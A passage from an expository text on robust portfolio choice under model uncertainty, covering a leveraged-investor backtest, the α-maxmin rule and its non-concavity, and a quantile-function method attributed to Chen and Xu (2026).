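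A portfolio started in January 2018 shows where the gain came from. The ordinary log investor put 942 per cent of wealth into the S&P 500, while the robust investor, with $\lambda=200$, put in 394 per cent and lost less in that year's two sharp falls. For a portfolio started in January 2017, when the index kept rising, the ordinary investor did better throughout. I would not read much into the averages. The overlapping windows cover only about five separate years, almost any rule that reduced such heavy borrowing would have helped in 2018, and the best $\lambda$ can be known only in hindsight.

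### Giving weight to the best case

Pricing softens the maxmin rule by making extreme models expensive. The *α-maxmin* rule keeps the set $C$ and also counts the best model in it:

$$J_\alpha(a)=(1-\alpha)\min_{P\in C}U(a,P)+\alpha\max_{P\in C}U(a,P).$$

Chen and Xu (2026), in *α-robust utility maximization with intractable claims*, write it this way, so $\alpha=0$ is maxmin and $\alpha=1$ is pure optimism. Many other authors put $\alpha$ on the worst case, so $\alpha=1$ is maxmin. A value of 0.7 can therefore describe a mostly cautious agent in one paper and a mostly optimistic one in another.

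The agent no longer plays a zero-sum game against nature, because a second model now enters the payoff and raises it. The rule can also stop being concave. Let the log investor's chance of heads lie between 0.4 and 0.6, with weight $\alpha=0.75$ on the best case. For a bet on heads, the weighted average of the worst chance, 0.4, and the best, 0.6, is 0.55, so a stake of 0.1 on heads is worth 0.0050. By symmetry, so is a stake of 0.1 on tails. Staying out lies halfway between the two bets but is worth 0, and no single probability could make both bets optimal.

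Treating the agent and the friendly model as a team against nature gives a zero-sum game again, but the team's payoff is not concave in its joint choice, and the two values differ. The team can guarantee 0.0050 if nature moves last and gets 0.0113 if nature moves first.

Chen and Xu avoid the game in a problem where the ambiguity concerns a future payment, such as an inheritance. Their investor trades in a complete market and knows the payment's distribution but not how it relates to the market. For utility functions that are weighted averages of exponential ones, the worst case is that the payment is low exactly when the investor's wealth is low, and the best case is the reverse. Expected utility in both cases depends only on the distributions of the two amounts, so the investor can choose the distribution of wealth instead of its value in each scenario.

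This change of variable removes the non-concavity. Suppose there are two equally likely market states, the payment is 0 or 2 with equal chances, and $\alpha=1$. Wealth of 1 in the first state and 3 in the second is worth $u(3)$, since in the best case the payment brings the total to 3 in both states. The reverse plan, with 3 in the first state and 1 in the second, is also worth $u(3)$. Their average, 2 in both states, is worth $\tfrac12u(2)+\tfrac12u(4)$, which is less for a risk-averse investor, so the value is not concave in the plan. When the investor chooses distributions instead, the first two plans are a single option because they have the same distribution.

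Let $Q(p)$ be the *quantile function* of wealth, the level below which wealth falls with probability $p$, and let $Q_\vartheta$ be that of the payment. The objective is

$$\int_0^1\Big[(1-\alpha)\,u\big(Q(p)+Q_\vartheta(p)\big)+\alpha\,u\big(Q(p)+Q_\vartheta(1-p)\big)\Big]dp,$$

which is strictly concave in $Q$ for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The investor meets the budget most cheaply by putting the highest wealth in the states where wealth costs least. Chen and Xu show that at most one quantile function is optimal and describe it by a pair of differential equations, which they solve numerically. The method needs no saddle point, but it relies on the market's own probabilities being known. With an unknown drift, the distribution of wealth would itself change with the model, and the investor could not choose it directly.
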